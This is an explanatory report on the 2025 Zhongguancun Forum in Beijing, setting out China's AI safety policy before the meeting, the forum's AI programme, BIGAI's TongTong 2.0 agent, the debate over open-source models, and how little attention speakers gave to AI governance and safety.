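# The 2025 Zhongguancun Forum annual meeting and its discussion of AI governance and safety

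## The forum and China's AI safety policy before March 2025

The Zhongguancun Forum, or ZGC Forum, is a state-backed science and technology conference in Beijing. It began in 2007 and is named after the technology district in the northwest of the city. Its 2025 annual meeting ran from 27 to 31 March, and AI took up much of the programme. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model whose trained weights anyone could download. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a Chinese standards committee, an industry alliance, a new network of research institutes and some of the country's most senior leaders took public positions on AI safety.

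### Hosts, format and size

The forum's permanent theme is "Innovation and Development", and the organisers add a new one for each meeting. The 2025 theme was "New Quality Productive Forces and Global Science and Technology Cooperation". "New quality productive forces" is the Chinese leadership's term for economic growth that comes from scientific and technological innovation and the new industries it creates, rather than from adding labour and capital. AI is a standard example, and *2025 ZGC Forum* (Lu and Yu, 2025) called it "a representative of new quality productive forces".

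The official notice from the ZGC Forum (2025) lists seven hosts: the Beijing municipal government, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the commission that supervises state-owned companies, the national academies of sciences and of engineering, and the China Association for Science and Technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the meeting. In 2021, the state news agency Xinhua (2021) listed only five hosts, without the NDRC or the commission for state-owned companies, so the two additions are both economic bodies. According to China Daily's *中关村论坛 Zhongguancun Forum* (2025), the Communist Party's Central Committee decided to make the forum a national-level platform. Beijing Daily's *Zhang Guoqing Attends and Opens the 2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2025) reports that Beijing's Party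 secretary, Yin Li, told the opening ceremony that President Xi Jinping had sent the forum congratulatory messages three times.

The meeting had five categories of activity: conference sessions, a technology trade fair, releases of research results and policy reports, a competition for start-ups and new technologies, and supporting events such as roadshows and cultural programmes. People's Daily (2025) counted 128 activities, with over a thousand speakers and participants from more than 100 countries and regions. The sessions included 10 "brand" forums and 50 "innovation" forums, which fits the official notice's figure of about 60 parallel forums (themed sessions that run alongside the main programme). Beijing Municipal Government's *Major Event Upcoming in Zhongguancun* (2025), published five days before the opening, gave a lower figure of "over 20 parallel sessions", which may cover only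 some of them. The forum has not met every year. People's Daily counted 15 earlier editions, and the list of yearly themes in Beijing Municipal Government's *About ZGC Forum* has no entry for 2015, 2016 or 2022.

Parallel sessions have their own organisers, often in several layers. One session in 2019 had two sponsors (the city's science commission and a national policy academy), a co-sponsor and 11 supporting bodies, according to BJAST (2019), the Beijing research academy whose think tank hosted it. The arrangement in 2025 was similar. The China Disabled Persons' Federation hosted a session on assistive technology that its Beijing branch organised, and an international design society hosted one on green design under the "guidance" of two official bodies, according to People's Daily and Beijing Daily's *Highlights of Beijing's People-to-People International Exchanges* (2025). More than 30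 international organisations and overseas institutions hosted or organised 18 of the parallel forums, by People's Daily's count.

The forum's official pages give no rules for how an organisation gets a session or picks speakers. Organisers seem to have a good deal of control over their own sessions. *Global High-Level Think Tank Forum for Science & Technology Innovation* (2025), a Bagevent registration page for a think-tank session with space for 400 to 500 people, offered free tickets, each subject to the organiser's approval. It would therefore be a mistake to read a speech at a parallel session as the agreed view of the seven national and municipal hosts, since it mainly reflects the body that organised the session.

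The forum's official notice includes exploring "global innovation rules and governance" among its aims, but AI safety had little place at the 2023 and 2024 meetings. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024 by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, counted six AI-focused forums at the 2023 meeting and seven in 2024, none of which focused on safety or governance. Speakers did raise safety in two of the 2024 sessions. The Tsinghua University professor Sun Maosong called for data sets to evaluate the safety of large models, and a researcher from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence discussed the risks of systems in which many AI agents interact. By comparison, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July, had 15 safety and governance forums out of 107 in 2024.

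### Anquan: safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which usually means preventing accidents and unintended harm, and "security", which means protection against attackers or against threats to the state. Translators choose between the two English words differently, even for the same text. In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a document titled in English *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The next day the government's English website carried Xinhua's report on it, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Some English titles use both words. The English name of a 2025 set of company pledges, reproduced by Secrss (2025), has "Security and Safety" where the Chinese has *anquan* once.

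An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation may think of models that deceive their developers or help someone make a weapon, when the Chinese text is mostly about censorship. For example, TC260's February 2024 technical document on assessing generative AI concentrates, according to Concordia AI, on content that violates "core socialist values", on discrimination and on commercial violations, and also mentions longer-term risks such as deception and self-replication. A reader who sees "AI security" may assume that the subject is hacking or state control and miss a passage about loss of human control. The only reliable way to tell is to check which risks a document lists.

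Official translators are aware of the choice between "safety" and "security". The Third Plenum, a major Communist Party meeting in July 2024, called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and Concordia AI notes that the official English used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had "security". The new wording may be a signal to foreign readers, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy because the Chinese word did not change.

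### The official position by March 2025

The Third Plenum listed AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters as a matter of national security and public safety, but did not specify what the oversight systems should do. Over the following months, official and semi-official bodies began to provide these details, mostly in documents and speeches with no legal force.

Interim measures on generative AI from July 2023 require anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the public in China to register it with the government. Concordia AI describes a demanding process, close to licensing, in which the developer tests the model against a bank of questions, regulators check its performance before release, and both the provincial and national internet authorities must approve it. Developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. But the tests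 deal mainly with politically sensitive content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. China had no binding requirements for its developers on frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

TC260's framework of 9 September 2024 does discuss such risks, including the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks and the loss of human control. It recommends research on explaining how models work, a system for tracking and sharing safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards. Its stated purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic proposals that China launched in October 2023. The framework has no legal force. DataGuidance's *China*, a legal overview of the text, classes it as guidance, "neither a mandatory law or regulation, nor a national standard".

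It could still matter, because guidance from TC260 sometimes becomes binding later. The question bank that developers use for registration is based on the risks in the committee's February 2024 document, which was on its way to becoming a national standard. In January 2025 the committee published a draft map of 24 current and future AI safety standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter covering the first quarter of the year, reports that the draft plans standards on loss of control, alignment and the safety of AI agents. One proposal is a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, although it was unclear whether anyone had started writing it. If standards like these entered the registration process, frontier risks would become part of a binding test, but this had not happened by March 2025.

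On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI, endorsed voluntary AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The firms agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously (including by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave), strengthen data and infrastructure security, be more transparent and advance research on frontier safety. The commitments also include "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which are particularly relevant to DeepSeek and Alibaba because both release model weights.

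The number of signatories was significant because only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had signed the international equivalent, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, reported that the creators of the Seoul text had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and suggested that the low turnout may not have been due to a lack of interest. The two sets of commitments overlap on transparency and research, but the Seoul text puts more weight on defining the level of risk that a company would treat as critical. This matters because a pledge to test a model means much less if nobody has decided which result would stop its release. The Chinese commitments also had no enforcement mechanism, but the think tank behind them asked signatories for details of their safety teams and evaluation data sets by 15 March 2025, twelve days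 before the ZGC Forum opened, which suggests that it expected companies to act on them.

In February 2025 China also acquired a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who would open the ZGC Forum the following month, represented Xi at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. At a side event there, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Its founding members are:

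- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- three laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two government-affiliated think tanks, one of them the think tank behind the company commitments

The most detailed study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), found that it was built to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. CnAISDA also did not seem to be set up to test models itself, although several of its members do. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly championed the association,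 wrote that it had government support, but it is not clear which part of the government she meant. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

CnAISDA's founding text nevertheless goes further than most Chinese official documents by proposing thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Some of the people involved plainly believe in such risks. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had said at WAIC in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Singer and colleagues think the state probably backs CnAISDA more because it wants to take part in global discussions than because it worries about catastrophe. At the launch, Fu also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist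 who has warned about releasing the weights of increasingly powerful models. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

Chinese leaders had also addressed AI safety in speeches, most prominently Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and one of the seven members of the Party's top body, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. Ding rejected the idea that safety and development conflict, and said that a driver on a highway needs reliable brakes to accelerate with confidence. The comparison presents safety favourably, but as a means of going faster. He also called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect, and said that China would not "engage in reckless international competition". Concordia AI notes that Chinese officials rarely use the label,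 and that when they applied it to financial risks, concrete government action tended to follow. However, the speech created no obligations, and its criticism of unrestrained competition also fitted China's long-standing objections to US export controls.

Two steps at the end of February carried more weight inside China. A revised National Emergency Response Plan, released on 25 February, lists AI safety among the risks that require monitoring, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. The plan is for government agencies and places no requirements on AI companies. On 28 February, the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on public safety, two months before it devoted another to AI itself. At the February session, it put AI risks under "public security", alongside disaster prevention, workplace accidents, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, and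 advocated "preemptive prevention" across all of these areas. Study sessions do not make law, but they show ministries and local governments what the leadership wants, and this one gave them a reason to treat AI as a possible cause of accidents as well as a source of growth.

The "Two Sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body, held from 4 to 11 March, added little to this. The premier's work report added references to large models and "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other physical machines) but did not address AI safety. The NDRC, one of the ZGC Forum's hosts, for the first time included "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications" in its own report. The legislature's standing committee committed only to "strengthen legislative research" on a general AI law during 2025.

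## AI and open source at the meeting, 27 to 31 March 2025

Large models and embodied AI, which the premier's work report had raised in early March, were prominent at the ZGC Forum three weeks later. Zhang (2025), in *Nation's expertise in AI tech spotlighted*, counted nearly 100 humanoid robots from 15 companies around the venues, where they worked as hosts, performers, receptionists and assistants. The organisers grouped many of the AI talks and launches under the heading "AI Theme Day". The idea dates from 2024, when the forum held its first "AI Day", according to Yuan (2024), in *Impact of AI felt throughout five-day event*. The 2025 Theme Day ran for the whole forum, although most of the AI sessions with a known date took place on Saturday 29 March.

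### The AI programme

*2025 ZGC Forum to spotlight AI* (2025), a preview by ICCSD, a UNESCO-affiliated centre in Beijing, gives the clearest outline of the programme. It lists two main forums, five thematic forums and ten other activities, matching the 17 AI activities that Zhang reported in China Daily. The seven forums match Concordia AI's count of AI-focused forums at the 2024 meeting, so AI's share of the formal programme may not have grown much after DeepSeek's success, though the two counts may use different criteria.

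Zhang wrote that the activities attracted more than 60 scientists, experts, officials and company heads. Global Times, using the forum's own data, reported around 100 speeches, 20 roundtables and 50 releases. A hundred speeches across 17 activities is about six each, which is plausible, but 60 people could only have given them if many spoke more than once. Zhang's figure therefore probably covers just the more prominent guests.

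One of the two main forums was the Future AI Pioneer Forum, which covered the state of research, opportunities for industry and future trends. ICCSD put it on Saturday, 29 March, which is probably correct. The livestream page from the state broadcaster CGTN, *Live* (2025), has a timestamp from the early afternoon of 28 March, but that shows when the page was last updated. The page gives no date for the session and invites viewers to tune in, so CGTN probably posted it a day ahead.

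The two known speakers at the Pioneer Forum were Kai-Fu Lee and Joseph Sifakis. Lee, a former president of Google China, chairs the investment company Sinovation Ventures and runs the AI company 01.AI. Sifakis, a winner of the 2007 Turing Award, spoke by video link about autonomous systems. In its preview, ICCSD promised announcements on computing infrastructure and AI agents, as well as a new research institution, which it did not name. None of ICCSD, CGTN or Zhang identified the organiser, so it is unclear whose views the session mainly reflected.

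The other main forum, the AI Future Forum, was for investors. Its organisers planned to sign an agreement for a technology fund and publish a ranking of Chinese cities and districts by investment potential. The five thematic forums were:

- the China Embodied Intelligence Conference
- the AI for Science Youth Forum
- the General AI Forum
- the AI Talent Development Forum
- the Blockchain and Privacy Computing Forum (privacy computing lets organisations analyse data without revealing it to one another)

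At the AI Talent Development Forum, also on 29 March, Shao Bin, director of the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, said that AI technologies were multiplying in China but that revolutionary applications were still scarce. Shao blamed problems with talent, technology, data and capital, and called for a system to link companies, universities, researchers and investors more closely.

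The organisers of some smaller events are easier to identify. The AI Presidents' Forum met on 29 March together with the award ceremony for the Wu Wenjun prize, a Chinese prize for AI research. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence hosted the forum and Harbin Engineering University organised it, according to the university's *Intelligent Systems* (2025). On the same day, the Beijing Association for Science and Technology and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom hosted the Future of the Internet Forum, which had about 180 participants, according to Global Times' *Global experts discuss future of the internet industry in Beijing* (2025). ICCSD does not include that session among its main or thematic AI forums, so the 17 activities leave out some related sessions.

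AI also came up in sessions on business and industrial policy. Corporate leaders discussed their use of AI at a forum on innovation in large companies. A session on future industries ranked AI first among ten and included a forecast that China's AI industry would reach 1.7 trillion yuan ($230 billion) within ten years. According to the forum's figures, more than 2,400 companies in Beijing's core AI industry produced an output of 300 billion yuan in 2024.

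### What came out of the sessions

The organisers announced ten scientific and technological achievements at the opening ceremony on 27 March. Most were unrelated to AI, including a fusion experiment, an ocean drilling ship and a gene therapy for blindness. The last two items were collections, one of AI applications developed in Beijing and one of the city's "major open-source achievements".

The Beijing Municipal Government's *2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Releases Scientific and Technological Achievements* (2025) describes two of the open-source projects. ChainMaker is a blockchain platform with more than three million lines of code, and its developers had released 21 updates. The Tiangong Open Source Initiative gives universities, research institutions and smaller start-ups a common base for research on embodied AI, built around the Tiangong robots. Neither is a large language model.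 ChainMaker is open source in the older sense that anyone can read and reuse its source code, whereas DeepSeek's models were open source only in that their weights were public, since the company had not published its training data.

Zhang picked out three releases from the AI sessions: TongTong 2.0, the AI100 Young Talent Program and the "Beijing frontier algorithm collaborative innovation matrix". Zhang did not explain the last two. The "matrix" is presumably a partnership between institutions that work on new algorithms, and AI100 may be the "talent development plan" in ICCSD's preview, but their names do not show who runs them, how much money they have or whom they support.

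Haidian, the district that contains Zhongguancun, launched a development called the Haidian AI Innovation Block at the 2024 forum. In 2025 a senior Haidian official, Xiao Dan, presented a plan for its next phase, with support for funding, space, data infrastructure, talent and finance. ICCSD also expected the launch of a platform to allocate Beijing's public computing power.

### TongTong and the meaning of AGI

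On 29 March, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) launched TongTong 2.0, which it called the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. The first version had been among the top ten achievements of the 2024 forum, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024). TongTong is a virtual girl who lives in a simulated world, although Yin, Lu and Li (2025) called it a robot in *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End*. BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, hopes the software can become the "brain" of physical robots.

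The day before the launch, the journal *Science* published a feature in which BIGAI explained what it means by an AGI agent. BIGAI reproduced the feature in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("Science magazine reports a Chinese research team's AGI breakthrough"). BIGAI and Peking University supported the feature, so it is best read as their own account. In it, Zhu compares large language models to parrots, which can mimic many words, and AGI to crows, which can achieve their own goals in the real world. A chatbot gets its task from the user, whereas TongTong is meant to have a system of values that gives rise to desires and goals, which in turn produce plans and actions.

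Zhu defines such an agent by three components, which together make up the "CUV framework":

- C is the cognitive architecture, the part that reasons, learns and makes decisions.
- U is a set of "potential functions", which represent how well the agent can understand its surroundings and act on them.
- V is a set of "value functions", which supply its motivation.

Each agent is a point in the mathematical space that these components define, and Zhu's team uses the same space to describe how an agent learns. BIGAI's evaluation, the Tong test, examines both abilities and values. For example, the testers might put the agent in a room with a baby crying on the floor. The agent's response can show whether it understands what is wrong and whether it has any motive to help.

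In this scheme, "general" refers to the kind of intelligence rather than its level. A five-year-old cannot do most adult jobs, but can move around, talk, guess what other people want and pursue goals in an unfamiliar room. BIGAI claims that TongTong has a similar combination of abilities.

There is little evidence for TongTong's reported age level. Global Times reported that TongTong had risen from the level of a two- to three-year-old in 2024 to that of a five- to six-year-old, but neither it nor Yin and colleagues gave test scores or described a comparison with real children. BIGAI also designed the test. Its researchers expected TongTong to reach the full cognitive abilities of a six-year-old by late 2025, but when BIGAI released version 3.0 on 29 March 2026, the reported level was still that of a five- to six-year-old, according to the Science and Technology Daily reporter He in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*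 ("World's first general agent TongTong 3.0 debuts"). BIGAI described large improvements in reasoning and social skills between the two versions. Either these improvements amounted to less than a year of child development, or the scale is too coarse to show them.

Zhu also thinks this design would make AGI easier to control. On a 2023 panel with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, Zhu proposed starting agents with a narrow range of abilities and values and widening it as they prove safe, much as self-driving cars are first allowed on particular roads. The proposal works only if engineers can read an agent's real motives from its value functions, and the feature gives no evidence that they can do this for a system much more capable than TongTong.

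Wang Zhongyuan heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is separate from BIGAI despite the similar name. He took a very different view of how close AGI was, putting it at least five to ten years away, "or even longer", in *Experts praise country's vision of AI development* (Cheng, 2025). Cheng defines AGI as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities in any real-world task. By that definition, TongTong is not AGI even if BIGAI's rating is right, since adults can do much that a five-year-old cannot. Wang and Zhu could therefore disagree about whether AGI exists even if they agreed about what TongTong can do.

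Wang's range starts in 2030, so it is too soon to judge his estimate. His account of the route has become more specific since then. At BAAI's annual conference in June 2026, he argued that AI was moving from predicting the next token, or fragment of text, to predicting the next physical state of the world, according to National Business Daily's *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026). This is closer to Zhu's emphasis on learning in a physical environment, although Wang still starts from prediction rather than values.

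### The case for open source

None of the main or thematic AI forums in 2025 had open source as its subject, which was unusual for the ZGC Forum. The 2023 agenda included a World Open Source Innovation Forum and a session on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023). In 2026 open-source AI was the focus of the core forum on AI Theme Day, which also inaugurated a Zhongguancun Artificial Intelligence Open Source Alliance (Beijing Municipal Government, *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference*, 2026). At the 2025 meeting the subject came up in speeches and interviews about other things, usually with DeepSeek as the example. Speakers tended not to separate claims about cost, the spread of AI and national strategy, though some of these have better evidence than others.

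Lee said the price of inference (running a trained model) had been falling tenfold each year. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, told Global Times that DeepSeek's model needs only relatively basic hardware. Wang said DeepSeek had shown that China could train models on a par with "ChatGPT 4" despite limited computing power.

These are mostly arguments for efficiency, and a company can train an efficient model and keep it closed. Lee's tenfold figure was about large models in general. Open weights, by contrast, let other companies run the model on their own machines or choose between competing hosts, which makes it hard for anyone to charge much more than the cost of the computing. Pan's point about hardware also needs qualifying, because the full version of R1 requires a server with several high-end chips, and only the smaller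 models derived from it run on ordinary computers.

The argument about diffusion is stronger, because openness itself helps the technology spread. A hospital or factory can adapt an open model without the developer's permission and without sending its data to another company. Pan said that DeepSeek had helped development across a broad range of industries, and Gao Xuefeng, the head of the data company Fabarta, said that many Chinese companies had stopped hesitating to invest in AI. Wang suggested that other countries and international institutions could adopt the technology too. *Spotlight on AI as future game changer*, Cheng's longer article on that spring's conferences, also quotes the venture capitalist Zhu Xiaohu, who advised start-ups to embrace open-source ecosystems and improve their products quickly in specialised industries. These comments all came from people in the business, two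 months after R1 came out, and none included figures for adoption.

At the launch of TongTong 2.0, Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, attributed China's AI boom to national planning and openness, including a strong commitment to open source. Global Times also presented TongTong as a product of "open-source innovation", although it did not report any release of TongTong's code or weights. DeepSeek is an awkward example for Li because a private hedge fund, not a state programme, funded it. The government could still claim some credit for research funding and education, and for allowing DeepSeek to publish its weights.

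Openness was also diplomatically useful to China in March 2025. The United States added BAAI to its export restriction list that month, and China could contrast itself with a country that restricts access to technology by giving away its models. Lu and Yu reported that Liu Tieyan, the president of Zhongguancun Academy, called openness and cooperation "the road to development" at the forum, but he was speaking about science in general and not defending open weights. China proposed export controls on some AI technologies in 2026, so openness did not become an unconditional policy.

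Zhu Songchun's position is some evidence against a single Chinese strategy. In a January 2025 interview, summarised in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he argued that China should explore several routes to AGI at once and not copy the American focus on language models that need huge amounts of data and computing power. The *Science* feature describes DeepSeek's low costs as good news for Zhu. But DeepSeek's models are large language models, so their success is weaker evidence that his alternative works than that the approach he criticises can become cheaper.

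Lee made the boldest claim of the meeting when he said DeepSeek's rise proved that "closed-source AI has no future". He had a commercial interest in this, since free models lower costs for the kinds of AI companies he runs and invests in. Twenty months later, the best public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all were closed. The best models with downloadable weights were Chinese and some months behind.

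If Lee meant that closed developers would lose their technical lead, he was wrong, at least up to December 2026. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, so open developers seem to have kept up with the leaders without overtaking them. A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. If a free model catches up within months, a closed developer has little time to charge a premium for any advance, and many customers can wait. But a closed developer can keep its customers by releasing a better model every few months.

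## What was said about AI governance and safety

Several speakers at the 2025 meeting raised safety or regulation, but usually briefly and in sessions about something else. None of the main AI forums, of which there were two, or the five thematic ones was about safety, ethics or law. The closest was the forum on blockchain and privacy computing, which dealt with ways of protecting data. A round-up by People's Daily and Beijing Daily describes six parallel forums run by non-governmental bodies, on subjects from disability to green design, and none of them was about AI safety. There may still have been a safety session, because the meeting had about 60 parallel sessions and the published coverage describes only some of them.

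### The AI youth conference

Safety came up most often at a conference for young AI researchers and entrepreneurs on the afternoon of 28 March. The conference was one of more than 20 supporting events, which Beijing Municipal Government's *Zhongguancun Forum to Organize Over 20 Supporting Events* (2025) previewed separately from the parallel forums. Haidian district's association for science and technology hosted the conference, and the science association of Tsinghua's science park organised it with TusStar, a start-up incubator. Its official subject was how young people in AI could lead the development of new quality productive forces.

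According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025), the conference displayed the efforts of Haidian's young researchers and companies to lead the "safe and reliable" (安全可靠) development of AI. The article ends with the hope that "safe, trustworthy and reliable" AI will drive economic growth. Both phrases come from the article's description of the event, not from a speaker, and the article doesn't define them or give a test that a system would have to pass. Both also omit "controllable", the last word of the official formula "safe, reliable and controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) treats the full formula as a possible sign of concern about loss of control, so the omission might be meaningful, but it's more likely that the writer just shortened a stock phrase.

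Two local officials were slightly more specific. Wang Meiyan, vice-chair of the Beijing Association for Science and Technology, asked participants to discuss AI safety and data privacy in depth, so that technology would serve human wellbeing. Yang Renquan, Haidian's deputy Party secretary, told young scientists to be "gatekeepers" of ethics as well as bold explorers of new technology. Yang's list of the district's industrial achievements included 1,300 AI companies, 26 start-ups worth over a billion dollars, and 76 large models that had passed registration, which is a legal check.

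At least two of the speakers work on AI safety professionally. Zeng Yi is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", according to *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). Superalignment is research on how to make AI systems act as humans intend even when they are much more capable than humans. At the youth conference, however, Zeng lectured on how AI for good could support sustainable development. Huanqiu praised the lecture but did not report its argument, so Zeng may well have discussed severe risks. Tian Tian, who heads the AI security company RealAI, joined a panel discussion on research, applications and education.

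### Sifakis on autonomous systems

Joseph Sifakis made the most developed argument about reliability and regulation at the Future AI Pioneer Forum. He had won his Turing Award for work on model checking, in which a computer goes through the states a design can reach and verifies that none breaks a given rule. Engineers use it for chips and for software that must not fail. This background helps explain why he talked about dependable machines in industry while Kai-Fu Lee, at the same session, talked about cheaper models and a boom in applications.

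According to Zhang, Sifakis began by calling autonomous systems "the ultimate stage in the development of AI". He said they arise because organisations want to automate further by "gradually replacing humans with autonomous agents". An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, pursues its goals in a changing environment without a person approving each step. Its reliability matters more than a chatbot's because it acts on its own mistakes, while a chatbot's user can ignore a bad answer.

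He then argued that China is well placed to make this transition because it has a broad industrial base and a unified domestic market. According to Cheng's report, he cited self-driving vehicles, smart cities, smart factories and intelligent farms as examples, and he thought they could give China "a dominant position in industrial AI" if it developed them well. He therefore advised China to concentrate on the core technologies for each field of application and to follow its own vision of AI, distinct from the United States'. He also said China should "balance the AI strategic game", presumably a reference to its rivalry with the United States, and work with like-minded countries to regulate AI so as to reconcile development and safety in society's interest.

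The claim about China's advantage is stronger for deployment than for reliability. Factories and farms provide data, places to test and customers who will pay for a machine that works every time. But neither Zhang nor Cheng gave a reason why the resulting AI would be more dependable than anyone else's. Model checking needs a precise description of the system and of what it must never do. A large neural network has billions of learned parameters, and nobody can yet describe its behaviour that precisely. A strong industrial base would help a country find failures in use, which is different from showing in advance that they will not happen.

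Sifakis's advice on regulation is also further from Chinese policy than it may seem. Chinese officials already held that development and safety can go together, as Ding Xuexiang said at Davos with a comparison to a car's brakes. But in the same speech, Concordia AI reported, Ding wanted the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, and in March a senior official who had helped draft the premier's work report repeated China's support for a UN framework. Sifakis proposed a smaller group of countries, though neither report says which. Such a group could agree on rules faster than the UN. If it left out the United States, its rules would not bind the companies with the most capable models, and people in any country could still download a dangerous open-weight model released outside the group.

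### Data, jobs, misuse and loss of control

Data was the only risk on which a national regulator is known to have announced concrete work at the forum. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and generative AI, spoke on 27 March about companies sending data abroad. Trivium China's *CAC promises more experimentation on cross-border data flow mechanisms* (2025) reports three measures:

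- guidelines on data exports for the finance and car industries, from the central bank and the industry ministry
- a "green channel" from the Ministry of Commerce to help foreign-invested companies through the security assessment for data exports
- CAC support for local governments that want to try new ways of managing data exports

All three would make it easier to move data out of China. The CAC had relaxed its export rules a year earlier, but progress since then had been slow, and Trivium China links the new promises to the government's efforts to attract foreign companies. The city of Beijing was also easing data exports. Beijing Municipal Government's *《北京市数据跨境流动便利化综合配套改革实施方案》政策解读* (2025), an explanation of the city's new plan for cross-border data, appeared on the day Wang spoke, though apparently not as part of the forum. It sets out 24 measures, including a second "negative list"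 for the city's free trade zone. A negative list names the kinds of data that still need official clearance, so that companies can export the rest more freely. The explanation includes "secure and controllable" among the plan's principles, but the main purpose is to help businesses.

In the reported speeches, no one discussed harmful or false content, the main concern of China's registration tests. Regulators were working on it outside the forum. *China TMT* (2025), by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that in March and April the CAC and the standards committee TC260 sped up work on standards for labelling AI-generated material.

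Sifakis described AI agents replacing people in organisations, but neither report of his speech covers what would happen to the workers. Three days before the ZGC Forum opened, KPMG's global chairman, Bill Thomas, spoke about employment at the China Development Forum, a Beijing meeting of officials and international executives. He said that governments, educational institutions and companies would have to work together to deal with AI's effects on jobs. China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能普惠包容发展专题研讨会* (2025), the organiser's summary of the session, also reports his warning that AI could widen inequality because about a third of the world's population is still offline.

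No reported speaker at the 2025 forum discussed the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons. At the 2024 forum, an executive from a cybersecurity company had warned that AI makes cyberattacks much easier to launch, according to *Data security in focus for safe AI use* (Fan, 2024). The company sold a large language model for defending networks, so it stood to benefit from such warnings. The omission in 2025 is more surprising because the Ministry of Science and Technology, one of the forum's hosts, supervises a think tank that published an article on AI and biological risk on 31 March, the forum's last day. According to Concordia AI's summary, the researchers warned that people could use AI protein-design tools to create bioweapons or new toxins, and recommended that China list dual-use technologies and register the institutions and people who work with them.

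Loss of control is also absent. Zhu Songchun's proposal to widen an agent's abilities gradually dates from 2023, and the reports of TongTong's launch do not repeat it. There was local interest in the problem, however, and Zeng's laboratory works on it. Researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory that shares the district's name, had also recently described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" in a Chinese security journal, citing warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

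### Why safety had so small a part

One possible explanation is that the forum exists to promote technology. The Beijing Municipal Government's preview listed cutting-edge technology first among the meeting's four main features. Huanqiu's *技术到产业全链路打通* (2025) ("Connecting the whole chain from technology to industry"), a report on the forum's corporate members, calls the forum a "debut stage" for new products and says it brings companies' work to policymakers' attention. Those members include Tencent and Zhipu AI, which had both endorsed the AI Safety Commitments in December and could have discussed safety if the organisers had wanted a session on it.

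Promotion cannot be the whole explanation, because WAIC also exists to promote AI and gives safety much more attention. The ZGC Forum also covered more than products. It held sessions on open science and science diplomacy, and nearly 200 people attended one on sustainable development, where participants released a joint initiative, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Initiative for Boosting Sustainable Development via Digital Sci-tech Released at Zhongguancun Forum* (2025). More plausibly, Chinese officials and organisers use different venues for different subjects. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke in Paris in February about promoting AI development while safeguarding security. When he opened the ZGC Forum six weeks later, the remarks Lu and Yu reported were about mutually beneficial cooperation in science and new productive forces.

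The other explanation is that journalists picked out achievements and left safety out. The two China Daily reports of Sifakis's speech are direct evidence of this. Zhang mentioned Sifakis's call for joint regulation in half a sentence, while Cheng left it out and reported only his remarks on China's industrial strengths. The press covered only a few of the speeches in the AI programme, so other remarks about safety probably went unreported too.

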